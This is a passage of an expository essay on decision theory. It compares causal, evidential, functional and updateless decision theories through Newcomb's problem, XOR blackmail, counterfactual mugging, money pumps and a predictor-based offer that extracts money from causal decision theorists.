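# Functional decision theory and the exploitation of causal decision theorists

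## Causal decision theory and what it means to exploit an agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. The standard answer is to pick the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) differ over which probabilities to use. CDT counts only what an act would bring about, while EDT uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent has chosen the act, and so also counts what the act is a sign of. The two usually agree, because most acts that are signs of a good outcome also help to cause it.

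They can disagree when a predictor has forecast the agent's choice and acted on the forecast before the agent chooses. Philosophers and computer scientists have used predictors to build cases in which an agent who follows CDT appears to hand over money for nothing. Critics use these cases to argue for a rival theory, either EDT or a newer one such as functional decision theory (FDT), under which agents choose as if they were fixing the output of their decision function wherever anyone computes or predicts it. How much the cases prove depends on what it means to exploit an agent. The puzzle that began the debate is not itself a case of exploitation.

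### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this, and nothing it does now can change the contents.

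| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Write K for a way things might stand that the choice cannot affect (here, whether the million is in the box), and V(A, K) for the value of doing A when K holds. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, a paper in the form of a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, gives the two rules in this shape:

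EDT value of A = sum over all K of P(K | A) × V(A, K)

CDT value of A = sum over all K of P(K) × V(A, K)

P(K | A) is the probability of K given that the agent does A. P(K) is the agent's probability for K before it treats its own choice as evidence. Causal decision theorists also use other formulas, some with conditionals such as "if I did A, K would hold". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the formulas yield equivalent advice wherever their background assumptions hold.

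Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Under EDT, as in the calculations in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. At 90 percent, the figures are $900,000 and $101,000. With these prizes, one-boxing is worth more under EDT whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

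Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy does not affect which option is better. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Since the choice cannot affect the contents, q is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever q is, as Spencer and Wells prove in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

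The same verdict follows without probabilities. One act causally dominates another if it does better in every state that the choice cannot affect, and the table shows that two-boxing does better by $1,000 in each column. The restriction to such states matters. Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. If the state of the windshield is held fixed, refusing always looks $10 better than paying. But her choice affects the windshield, and a new one costs $1,000, so she should pay.

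Spencer and Wells nonetheless reject the principle that one must never choose a causally dominated act. They start from a case in which an agent may take either an envelope holding $40 or one of two opaque boxes that hold $100 between them. A hostile predictor put the whole $100 in whichever box she expected the agent to leave, or $50 in each if she expected the agent to take the envelope. Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more in expectation, and CDT favors a box over the envelope. Yet the box the agent takes will very probably be empty. Spencer and Wells think a rational agent takes the envelope, and they use such cases to construct counterexamples to the principle. They still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, on other grounds, so rejecting the principle does not by itself commit anyone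 to one-boxing.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, but this difference has not settled the case against CDT. The philosopher David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was already absent when they chose. On his view, the predictor had reserved the riches for people who would choose irrationally.

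Lewis did not think this reply should persuade a one-boxer. If a predictor convincingly announces that she has rewarded a certain choice, her announcement makes that choice rational by EDT's standard. The one-boxer therefore holds that a predictor can richly reward irrational choices only by surprise, and Newcomb's predictor surprises nobody. Each side can hold its view consistently, and Lewis called the matter a standoff.

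The philosopher James Joyce gave an influential version of the causalist reply in 1999. As Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) report it in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, the CDT agent makes the best of its situation, and the one-boxer does not. On this view, the two-boxer gets less because the predictor gave it a worse situation, not because it chose badly. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, draws the underlying distinction between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions. Gallow's two-boxer illustrates the reply with a 90 percent accurate predictor. People who take both boxes find $101,000 on average and take all of it, while people who take one box find $901,000 on average and leave $1,000 behind.

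Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the "opportunity defence" and argues that it conflicts with a common view about free will. On that view, an agent has no opportunity to do otherwise if a hidden controller would have stepped in had the agent leaned the other way, even though the controller never needs to. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this view cannot also use the opportunity defence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reject the defence because they deny that the predictor rewards irrationality. They grant that a predictor who paid only those who choose by alphabetical order would be unfair, since she would be paying for a method of deciding. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she foresees, and anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

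Two-boxers compare the choices while holding the contents of the box fixed, whereas one-boxers hold the predictor's accuracy fixed, so that the contents vary with the choice. Bank balances can't settle which comparison is right, and neither of Gallow's two characters changes their mind. Philosophers disagree too. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39 percent of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 percent towards one. Decision theorists were less divided, with 73 percent of 48 for two boxes and 21 percent for one, according to a breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

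### Losses an agent could have declined

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a different kind of failure. They point out that it is too easy to criticize a theory because its followers do worse than those of another, since someone can always design a problem that pays people simply for using the other theory. Losing money one could have kept by walking away is harder to excuse. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer leaves $1,000 richer and, expecting the opaque box to be empty, would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. In the envelope case, too, the agent risks only a smaller gain.

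Exploiting an agent means getting it to accept a loss, expected or certain, that it could have avoided by declining. Joyce's reply, that an agent did poorly because its options were poor, is much weaker in such a case, because the agent could have declined and kept everything it had. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a seller predicts which box a buyer will leave behind and fills the boxes accordingly, and CDT customers buy anyway.

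Voluntary loss also gives the subject more practical importance. Newcomb's predictor gives away up to a million dollars and gets nothing back, so it is hard to see why anyone would play her part. A person could think one-boxing correct and still follow CDT, on the reasonable ground that the problem will never come up. A scheme that moves money from the agent to somebody else is more likely to arise, because anyone who can predict the agent well enough has a reason to set it up.

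A causalist can dispute whether an offer carries an expected loss, because CDT and EDT disagree about how to compute expectations. A CDT agent that accepts a losing offer has calculated, at that moment, that it stands to gain. A certain loss avoids this dispute, because it is a loss under any assignment of probabilities.

### Dutch books and money pumps

A Dutch book is a set of offers, each acceptable to the agent when made, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose someone assigns a 60 percent probability to rain tomorrow and also a 60 percent probability to no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they spend $1.20 to receive $1.

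A money pump exploits an agent's preferences in the same way. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a job candidate who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

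Losing money to an exploiter shows a fault in the agent only under certain conditions. Someone who has already seen the result of a race can sell losing tickets to a sensible bettor, whose loss reflects only ignorance. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, and that the exploiter not rely on knowledge the agent lacks. This seems to rule out predictors, since a seller who has forecast the buyer's choice knows more than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and pass them to the seller, who never looks inside. Buyer and seller then have the same information about the contents, and the seller still profits.

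### Choosing when more choices will follow

When offers come one after another, the result depends on how the agent treats its own later choices. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives an example without a predictor. An agent, like many people, prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but also prefers a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400.

At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends with no prize. Otherwise, the position of a switch at 12:05 determines the prize. The agent gets $2,400 if the switch is on Y, and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500 if it is on X. The switch starts on Y, and the agent may pay a penny to move it before noon and another penny to move it after the roll. Before noon, X gives a 33 percent chance of $2,500 and Y gives a 34 percent chance of $2,400, so the agent prefers X. If the die then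 shows 34 or less, Y guarantees the $2,400, and the agent prefers Y.

An agent chooses myopically when it ignores what it will choose later. A myopic agent pays a penny to move the switch to X and, if the game goes on, a second penny to move it back. The agent ends up poorer than if it had never touched the switch, whatever the die shows.

An agent that uses sophisticated choice predicts its later choices and takes them into account when it decides. It predicts that it would undo the first move, so it keeps its penny and leaves the switch on Y. It loses no money, but it doesn't get the gamble it preferred at the start. If someone offered to lock the switch on X, it might well pay for the lock, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before he reached the Sirens.

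Resolute choice is carrying out the plan one judged best at the start, even if a later step no longer looks best. The resolute agent pays one penny, moves the switch to X and leaves it there without needing a lock, although after the roll it would rather have Y. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resoluteness partly because a resolute agent doesn't have to spend resources on binding itself. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to follow a plan that one now, all things considered, prefers to drop. He adds that if the agent sticks to the plan by changing its preferences, that only suggests something was wrong with the old ones.

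An agent with foresight can still be made to lose money. Gustafsson shows this by rearranging the offers. Applied to the dean's contracts, the dean first proposes that the candidate pay $20 to keep the full professorship, with no further offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to exchange it for the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that, for the assistant post. A sophisticated candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would swap the full professorship for the assistant post. One step earlier, the choice is between the associate post and the assistant post, and the candidate would take the associate post. The first choice is then between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, so the candidate pays $20 to keep a contract they already have.

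Agents with preferences like these violate expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent preferences over gambles, and a causal decision theorist can criticize them too. The cases against CDT are more troubling because the agent's preferences may be consistent. A causal decision theorist may still object to judging a whole sequence of choices at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article defends the view that an agent directly controls only its present choice, so a sequence is rational if each choice in it is. Gustafsson replies that in his own cases the first payment may be rational given the agent's preferences, and that his argument is against those preferences.

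Below, "naive CDT" means CDT applied to each choice separately, without committing to a plan or checking whether the choice remains best once made. A naive CDT agent can be myopic, or it can be sophisticated and forecast its own future choices as it would any other fact about the world. It cannot be resolute, because it recalculates at each later choice. Gustafsson uses "naive" differently, for an agent who starts on an attractive plan without asking whether it will stick to it.

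## How functional and updateless decision theories choose

Under both CDT and FDT, an agent imagines changing one thing, works out what would follow, and picks the change with the best results. A CDT agent imagines changing its act, while an FDT agent imagines changing the output of its decision function, the procedure that turns its beliefs and goals into a choice. The theories recommend different choices only when something besides the agent's own behavior depends on that output. The standard example is a predictor's forecast.

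### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, and both display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but anyone who reads one can be fairly sure what the other shows, because both machines compute the same sum. This inference works even if the machines differ in design. Slight unreliability, such as the chance that a cosmic ray corrupts one display, would weaken it but not destroy it.

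Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two things that would both differ if the same function had a different output. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever her calculator shows, her note depends on the output causally as well as subjunctively. A coincidental similarity is not enough. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

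A good predictor needs some model of the agent, and to the extent that the model is accurate, it computes the same function as the agent does. An FDT agent therefore treats the forecast as something that varies with its own decision, even though it knows that the predictor made the forecast yesterday and that no signal travels back in time. For the same reason, it cooperates with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

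### The rule

The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causal structure as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. His operation do(X = v) sets X to the value v, follows the arrows leading out of X, updates everything they reach and leaves the rest alone. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to write the two theories side by side:

CDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

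FDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E stands for expected value, V for the value of the outcome, x for the agent's observations, P for its probabilities and G for its graph. For a CDT agent, the arrows in G represent causes. For an FDT agent they also represent logical and mathematical dependence, so one arrow can run from the decision function to the agent's act and another to the predictor's forecast. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's own model that represents the output of the FDT procedure when it runs on P, G and x. The definition refers to itself, but this is harmless because the agent needs only a name for the output to reason about it, and doesn't need to know in advance what the output is.

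Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a conference paper that reached the *Journal of Philosophy* as Levinstein and Soares (2020), write the rule as a sum over states of the world, like the formulas for EDT and CDT given earlier:

FDT value of a = sum over all s of P(s | do(fdt(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

Here s is a state and u(a, s) is the value of doing a in that state. Replacing do(fdt(P, G) = a) with do(Act = a) turns the formula back into CDT. Their slogan is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

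Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 percent of the time. To evaluate one-boxing, the CDT agent sets its act to one-boxing. No arrow leads from the act to the contents of the box, so the probability of the million doesn't change, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The FDT agent sets the output of its decision function to one-boxing. Arrows lead from that output to the prediction and then to the box, so the probability that the box is full becomes 0.99. If the agent sets the output to two-boxing, that probability becomes 0.01.

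Under FDT, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same as under EDT. Both theories give a 0.99 probability that the box is full if the agent one-boxes, EDT because one-boxing is evidence of a full box and FDT because the predictor has computed the same function as the agent.

An FDT agent that knows it will take one box is 99 percent sure that the million is there, but it still leaves the other $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent can imagine taking both boxes only by imagining that its decision procedure returned a different answer. The predictor would then have reached that answer too, and would probably not have put the million in the box.

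They treat the dominance argument for two-boxing in the same way. In their view, varying the choice while holding the forecast fixed is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They argue that every method of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, and that the causal notion only restates CDT. That is fair, but it applies equally to FDT's notion, so neither side can appeal to dominance without assuming its own theory.

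Soares and Levinstein describe a case in which they think the causally dominated act is plainly the best. Death, a perfect predictor, has already decided where he will look for the agent tomorrow. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo, or climb Mount Olympus. Either city is worth $1,000 if Death is elsewhere and nothing if he is there. Dying on Olympus is worth $500 because it includes a conversation with the gods, while surviving there is worth minus $1 because of the climb. Wherever Death has decided to go, either city is worth more than the mountain, so no standard version of CDT can recommend climbing. But an agent that goes to a city always meets Death there and gets nothing, while an agent that climbs gets $500. The case is structurally close to Spencer and Wells's envelope and boxes.

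### A letter that exploits evidential decision theory

EDT also recommends one box and the climb, so a defender of FDT needs a case where the two theories disagree. In the traditional test against EDT, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. EDT seems to advise against smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend dropping this example because it requires an agent that is unsure of its own desires. They instead use XOR Blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein (2015) devised in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

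A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and the homeowner would pay, or the house has termites and the homeowner would refuse. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) The letter explains this arrangement. For simplicity, assume the predictor never errs.

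| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Letter arrives, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| Would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter arrives, loses $1,000,000 |

When the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays. She reasons that if she pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000, while if she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000.

Paying does not affect whether a house has termites, however, so payers and refusers have them equally often. Suppose that one house in a hundred has termites. Someone disposed to pay loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, and someone disposed to refuse loses $10,000. Paying is correlated with having a termite-free house only among people who receive the letter, because the predictor chose who would receive it. With a hundred EDT homeowners, she would on average send 99 truthful letters and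 collect $99,000.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent takes the state of the house as given and sees that paying would only cost her $1,000. If she has termites and is asked what would have happened had she paid, she says the letter would still have come and she would have been $1,000 poorer, which would mean an infallible predictor had erred. The FDT agent says the letter would not have come, because her graph has arrows from the decision function to the forecast and the letter, but none to the termites.

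EDT's standard defense against examples like the smoking one is that once an agent knows her own desires, her act gives no further evidence about what caused them. This doesn't help in XOR Blackmail, because the EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly, and even if she already expects to pay. The only exception is when she is certain that she will refuse, because paying then has probability zero and EDT cannot evaluate such an act.

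Still, evidential reasoning alone does not produce the loss. An EDT agent who could choose her response before any letter came would compare an expected loss of $10,990 from paying with $10,000 from refusing, and would decide to refuse. She pays because she takes account of the letter's arrival before asking which act would be better news. Much of the problem therefore comes from how she responds to an observation, and FDT also differs from CDT on that point.

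### From acts to policies

Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas for CDT and FDT use the observation x differently. A CDT agent conditions on x, which removes every possibility in which the agent would have seen something else. An FDT agent keeps its original probabilities and uses x only to identify that it is choosing the output for x.

A version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher published in 2006 shows the difference. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When CDT and EDT agents see both boxes full, they take everything, since they can see the money. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000. If its procedure returns "one box" for this observation, the predictor puts in the million 99 percent of the time, and in the remaining 1 percent the agent sees an empty box and takes the $1,000, for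 an average of $990,010. If the procedure returns "both", the average is $11,000. The agent includes the cases with an empty box in its calculation even when it sees a full one.

Drescher is one of several writers who anticipated FDT. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a related view of assurances and threats in 1994. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, written up in 2010, the agent already chose as if it were determining the output of a computation, but it still updated on its observations in the ordinary way. The computer engineer Wei Dai introduced the updateless step. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's.

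Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being a program, S, that receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return a string Y. S chooses by working out what would follow if it returned a given Y on X instead of something else. Any program that calls S with the input X would get that Y, and the output of any other program logically bound to give the same answers as S would change too. Dai treats the physical world as one large program that runs S, perhaps in several places. S assigns weights to the different programs the world might be and returns the output with the best results under those weights.

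S never revises its weights in light of X. If S never receives X in a possible world, and that world doesn't depend on how S would answer X, then it contributes the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the comparison. In everyday cases the result is the same as if S had updated. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and S states the probability that the next one is red. The outputs that score best on average are the ones a Bayesian would give, which are the fraction of red balls among those left.

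Dai's original algorithm chose one output for one input. This causes difficulty when the best answer to one input depends on the answer to another. Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in separate rooms, one red and one blue, and each gets $10 if they press different buttons. The copy in the red room can't tell which button is better until it knows what the blue room's copy will do, and that copy has the same problem. If the agent chooses a policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible observation, it can pick "left if red, right if blue" and both copies get paid. Dai made this change in a later post. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the resulting formula:

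EU(f) = sum over all E of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is one possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its value. The agent finds the policy with the highest total before considering any input. When the input X arrives, it does what that policy prescribes for X. This is the usual form of updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer FDT agents to choose policies, but state the rule in terms of acts for simplicity. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

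UDT resembles resolute choice, but it doesn't require the agent to have made a plan. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have judged best beforehand, even if it has only just learned of the problem.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the case that best isolates this feature. A perfectly honest predictor tells the agent that she tossed a fair coin and it came up tails. She asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. She adds that if the coin had come up heads, she would have given the agent $10,000, but only if she had predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The agent knew nothing about the arrangement until now and will never meet her again.

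Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. UDT and FDT therefore recommend paying. Paying costs $50 on average, and each percentage point it adds to the chance that the predictor forecasts payment is worth $50, so paying is the better policy if it raises that chance by more than one point. If she is equally accurate about payers and refusers, this means she must be right more than 50.5 percent of the time.

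CDT and EDT agents refuse when she asks. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that they would have agreed if she had asked before the toss. UDT therefore differs from both older theories in Nesov's case, whereas an EDT agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem and a CDT agent also refuses the blackmailer.

The obvious objection is that the agent already knows it has lost the toss, so paying the $100 gains it nothing and it will never receive the $10,000. Nesov raises this objection himself and leaves the question to his readers. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, develops it into an argument. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem expects a profit and usually gets it, but someone who first hears of the mugging after the coin has landed on tails can expect none. Armstrong thinks this agent is lucky to have learned the result before committing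 to anything, and has no reason to undo that luck.

He strengthens the objection by replacing the coin flip with a fact of arithmetic. Suppose the predictor asks for the $100 because 17 × 19 = 323. The agent may briefly be unsure that this is right, but it would be odd to hurry into a commitment to pay instead of doing the multiplication. Defenders of UDT therefore have to say how far back the agent should go for its "prior" beliefs, and whether those beliefs should include doubts about arithmetic that a few seconds of thought would remove.

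Armstrong accepts that an agent with time to prepare should turn itself into one that pays, and that any reasonable agent would do so early. The remaining disagreement is about agents that didn't prepare. One of the commenters below Nesov's post defends paying even then. If the predictor told you that she would have given you $10,000, but that her simulation showed you refusing to pay $100, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. The commenter argues that being that sort of person consists in paying when the coin lands on tails. Someone who plans to pay but then refuses was never that sort of person, and a good predictor would have noticed.

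In a symmetric version of the problem, the payoff doesn't depend on luck. However the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then hands over $10,000 if she forecast that the agent would have paid on the opposite result. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and an agent that always refuses gets nothing. This strengthens the case for paying, because nobody can attribute the payers' gains to the toss. But it is the same "Why aren't you rich?" argument made in Newcomb's problem, and a causalist who was unmoved by it there can repeat Lewis's reply that the $10,000 was already won or lost when the agent chose.

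Another commenter imagines a second being, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If the agent might meet either, its best policy depends on how likely each is. With Nesov's stakes, paying is better only if the chance of meeting the second being is below about 33 percent. An updateless agent does not revise its prior, so it must keep choosing by the odds it started with. The usual answer is that someone who has heard of only one of these beings has no reason to give the other much weight.

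An agent that refuses to pay in the mugging is not exploited in the relevant sense, because it keeps everything it had. Paying is advantageous only if the agent has good reason to believe in both the coin and the forecast, and an updateless agent that took a stranger's word for them would be easy to rob. One commenter claimed to be the predictor and told every reader that the coin had landed on tails and that they owed him $100, to which another replied, "I don't believe you." Critics have also raised the objection about ignoring what one can plainly see in a case with far higher stakes, called Bomb.

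An undated forum post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, suggests a compromise that keeps the verdicts but explains them by a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self, rather than by a new theory of rational choice. This makes paying easier to accept. It also lets a causalist agree that paying is admirable but deny that decision theory requires it.

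### Outputs a function cannot have

FDT's main technical gap concerns the supposition its rule relies on, that the agent's decision function returns a particular output. A function that returns "one box" on a given input does so by logical necessity, so asking what would happen if it returned "both" is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Ordinary logic cannot settle the question, because every statement follows from a contradiction. It makes both "if the function returned 'both', the box would be full" and "if the function returned 'both', the box would be empty" true. The agent needs a theory of logical counterfactuals that accepts the second statement and rejects the first.

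Soares and Fallenstein said that such a theory would have to explain which laws of logic an algorithm would break if it returned a different output, and what would then happen to other algorithms and logical truths. They were not certain that these questions have meaningful answers. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid these questions by assuming that the agent already has a correct graph. Pearl showed how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for arrows that represent logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding one may be the largest open problem for FDT.

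Having the agent ask "What if I ran a different function?" avoids impossibilities, since running a different function is possible, but it leaves the original problem unsolved. Newcomb's predictor made a forecast about the agent's actual function, so to get the right answer, the agent has to imagine that everyone who forecast the old function had forecast the new one. It then still needs to know which things in the world would change along with the function.

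Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They say that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that people manage well enough when thinking about how others will predict them. The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect, however, because someone exploring an unproved conjecture does not yet know that it is false, whereas an agent may be able to work out its own choice.

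Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, study this situation in a simple choice between $5 and $10. An agent that is sure it will take the $10 may conclude that if it took the $5, it would have to be blind. This belief is harmless because the agent still takes the larger sum. A similarly absurd belief about the $10 would be harmful, because the agent would leave the $10 and never discover its mistake. An agent could test such beliefs by occasionally choosing at random, but Demski and Garrabrant find that learning from these choices still gives wrong answers in some cases. A natural example is a predictor that fills a box because the agent usually takes only that box. If the agent once takes both boxes at random, it still finds the box full and learns nothing about what deliberate two-boxers find.

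Infra-Bayesian decision theory, a more recent approach, tries to avoid impossible suppositions. It replaces the agent's single probability distribution with a set of them, and the agent picks the policy whose worst case within the set is best. When assessing a policy, the agent considers only outcomes consistent with following that policy. If a problem repeats often enough, the agent makes the same choices as FDT, provided that outcomes never depend on what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero.

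*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. The researchers tested it on a small Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent and both when it was below, which is the best policy for these payoffs. But the agent didn't have to learn the payoffs, the accuracy or how the forecast depended on its policy, because the researchers supplied them. The work is progress in computing a good policy once that dependence is known, but finding the dependence remains as hard as before.

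### When two algorithms count as similar

Even with a theory of impossible outputs, an FDT agent would have to know which parts of the world run its function. Exact copies are easy to identify, but real predictors use approximations. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT needs an account of how similar two algorithms must be for one to vary with the other, and they knew of no full one.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes two kinds of predictor that such an account would have to distinguish. One kind sorts people into categories by facts such as their age, school grades and place of birth, and predicts that each person will choose what most people in their category have chosen. Neal argues that such a predictor could exist today and be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, but that the right choice is to take both. The other kind is almost never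 wrong, which Neal thinks is possible only if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. The agent then can't tell whether it is the real participant or the simulation, and since it might be the simulation, its choice might cause the predictor to fill the box. Neal concludes that even CDT recommends one box in this case.

For an FDT agent, a simulation is a clear case of subjunctive dependence, but a prediction based on categories is not. A forecast from someone's school grades involves no model of their reasoning and would have been the same if they had reasoned differently about the problem, so it looks more like the color of the calculator in Tokyo. But the records come from people who reasoned about the same boxes, some of them perhaps in much the same way. Both kinds of predictor could be equally accurate, and EDT would then treat them alike. FDT's answer depends on a judgment about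 how the forecast came about, which its formula takes as an input.

Soares and Levinstein run into a related difficulty with a case from James Joyce. An agent is aiming a gun at a despot. Shooting is worth 10 if the bullet hits and minus 30 if it misses, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people much readier to shoot and also makes them miss. If the graph has an arrow from the lesion to the decision function, FDT gives the same answer as CDT, which they regard as wrong. They reject that graph because no lesion can alter what a mathematical function returns. The lesion must instead override the function in some people. On one way of filling in the details, FDT recommends shooting whenever the function determines the action, since the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

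They concede that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Causal decision theorists give much the same explanation for two-boxers' lower winnings. This explanation may be sound in both cases, but a functional decision theorist who relies on it can't also treat average winnings as the final test of a theory.

Researchers who work with language models have a practical substitute for a theory of similarity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies whether signs of similarity lead models to cooperate. One of its tests measures how similar two models are by how often they give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and related problems. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34 percent of the time. The measure is easy to compute, but it compares answers rather than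 the procedures that produce them, so two models could agree on every question in the test and still answer a new one differently.

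## A seller who predicts which box the buyer will take

A CDT agent gains $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and pays the termite blackmailer nothing. But in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, such an agent loses its own money on average, in a single decision, even though it knows all the rules.

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to take. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average amount of money, and he has no coin or other random device whose result she couldn't predict. The table shows what he gains or loses after paying for the box.

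| | Seller expected box 1 | Seller expected box 2 | Seller expected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

### Two valuations of the same box

Whenever the buyer takes a box, there is a 75 percent chance that the seller saw it coming and left that box empty. She collects $1 and gives away $3 in the other quarter of cases, so her expected gain is

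$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

The buyer's expected loss is the same 25 cents. A CDT buyer calculates differently. Let p1, p2 and p0 be the probabilities he gives, before deciding, to the seller's having expected box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 is full unless she expected him to take it, so he thinks it is full with probability p0 + p2. Box 2 is full with probability p0 + p1. Since p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1,

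(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0

The buyer's probabilities that each box is full add up to at least 1, so whatever he believes about the forecast, he thinks at least one box has an even chance or better of being full. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys a box.

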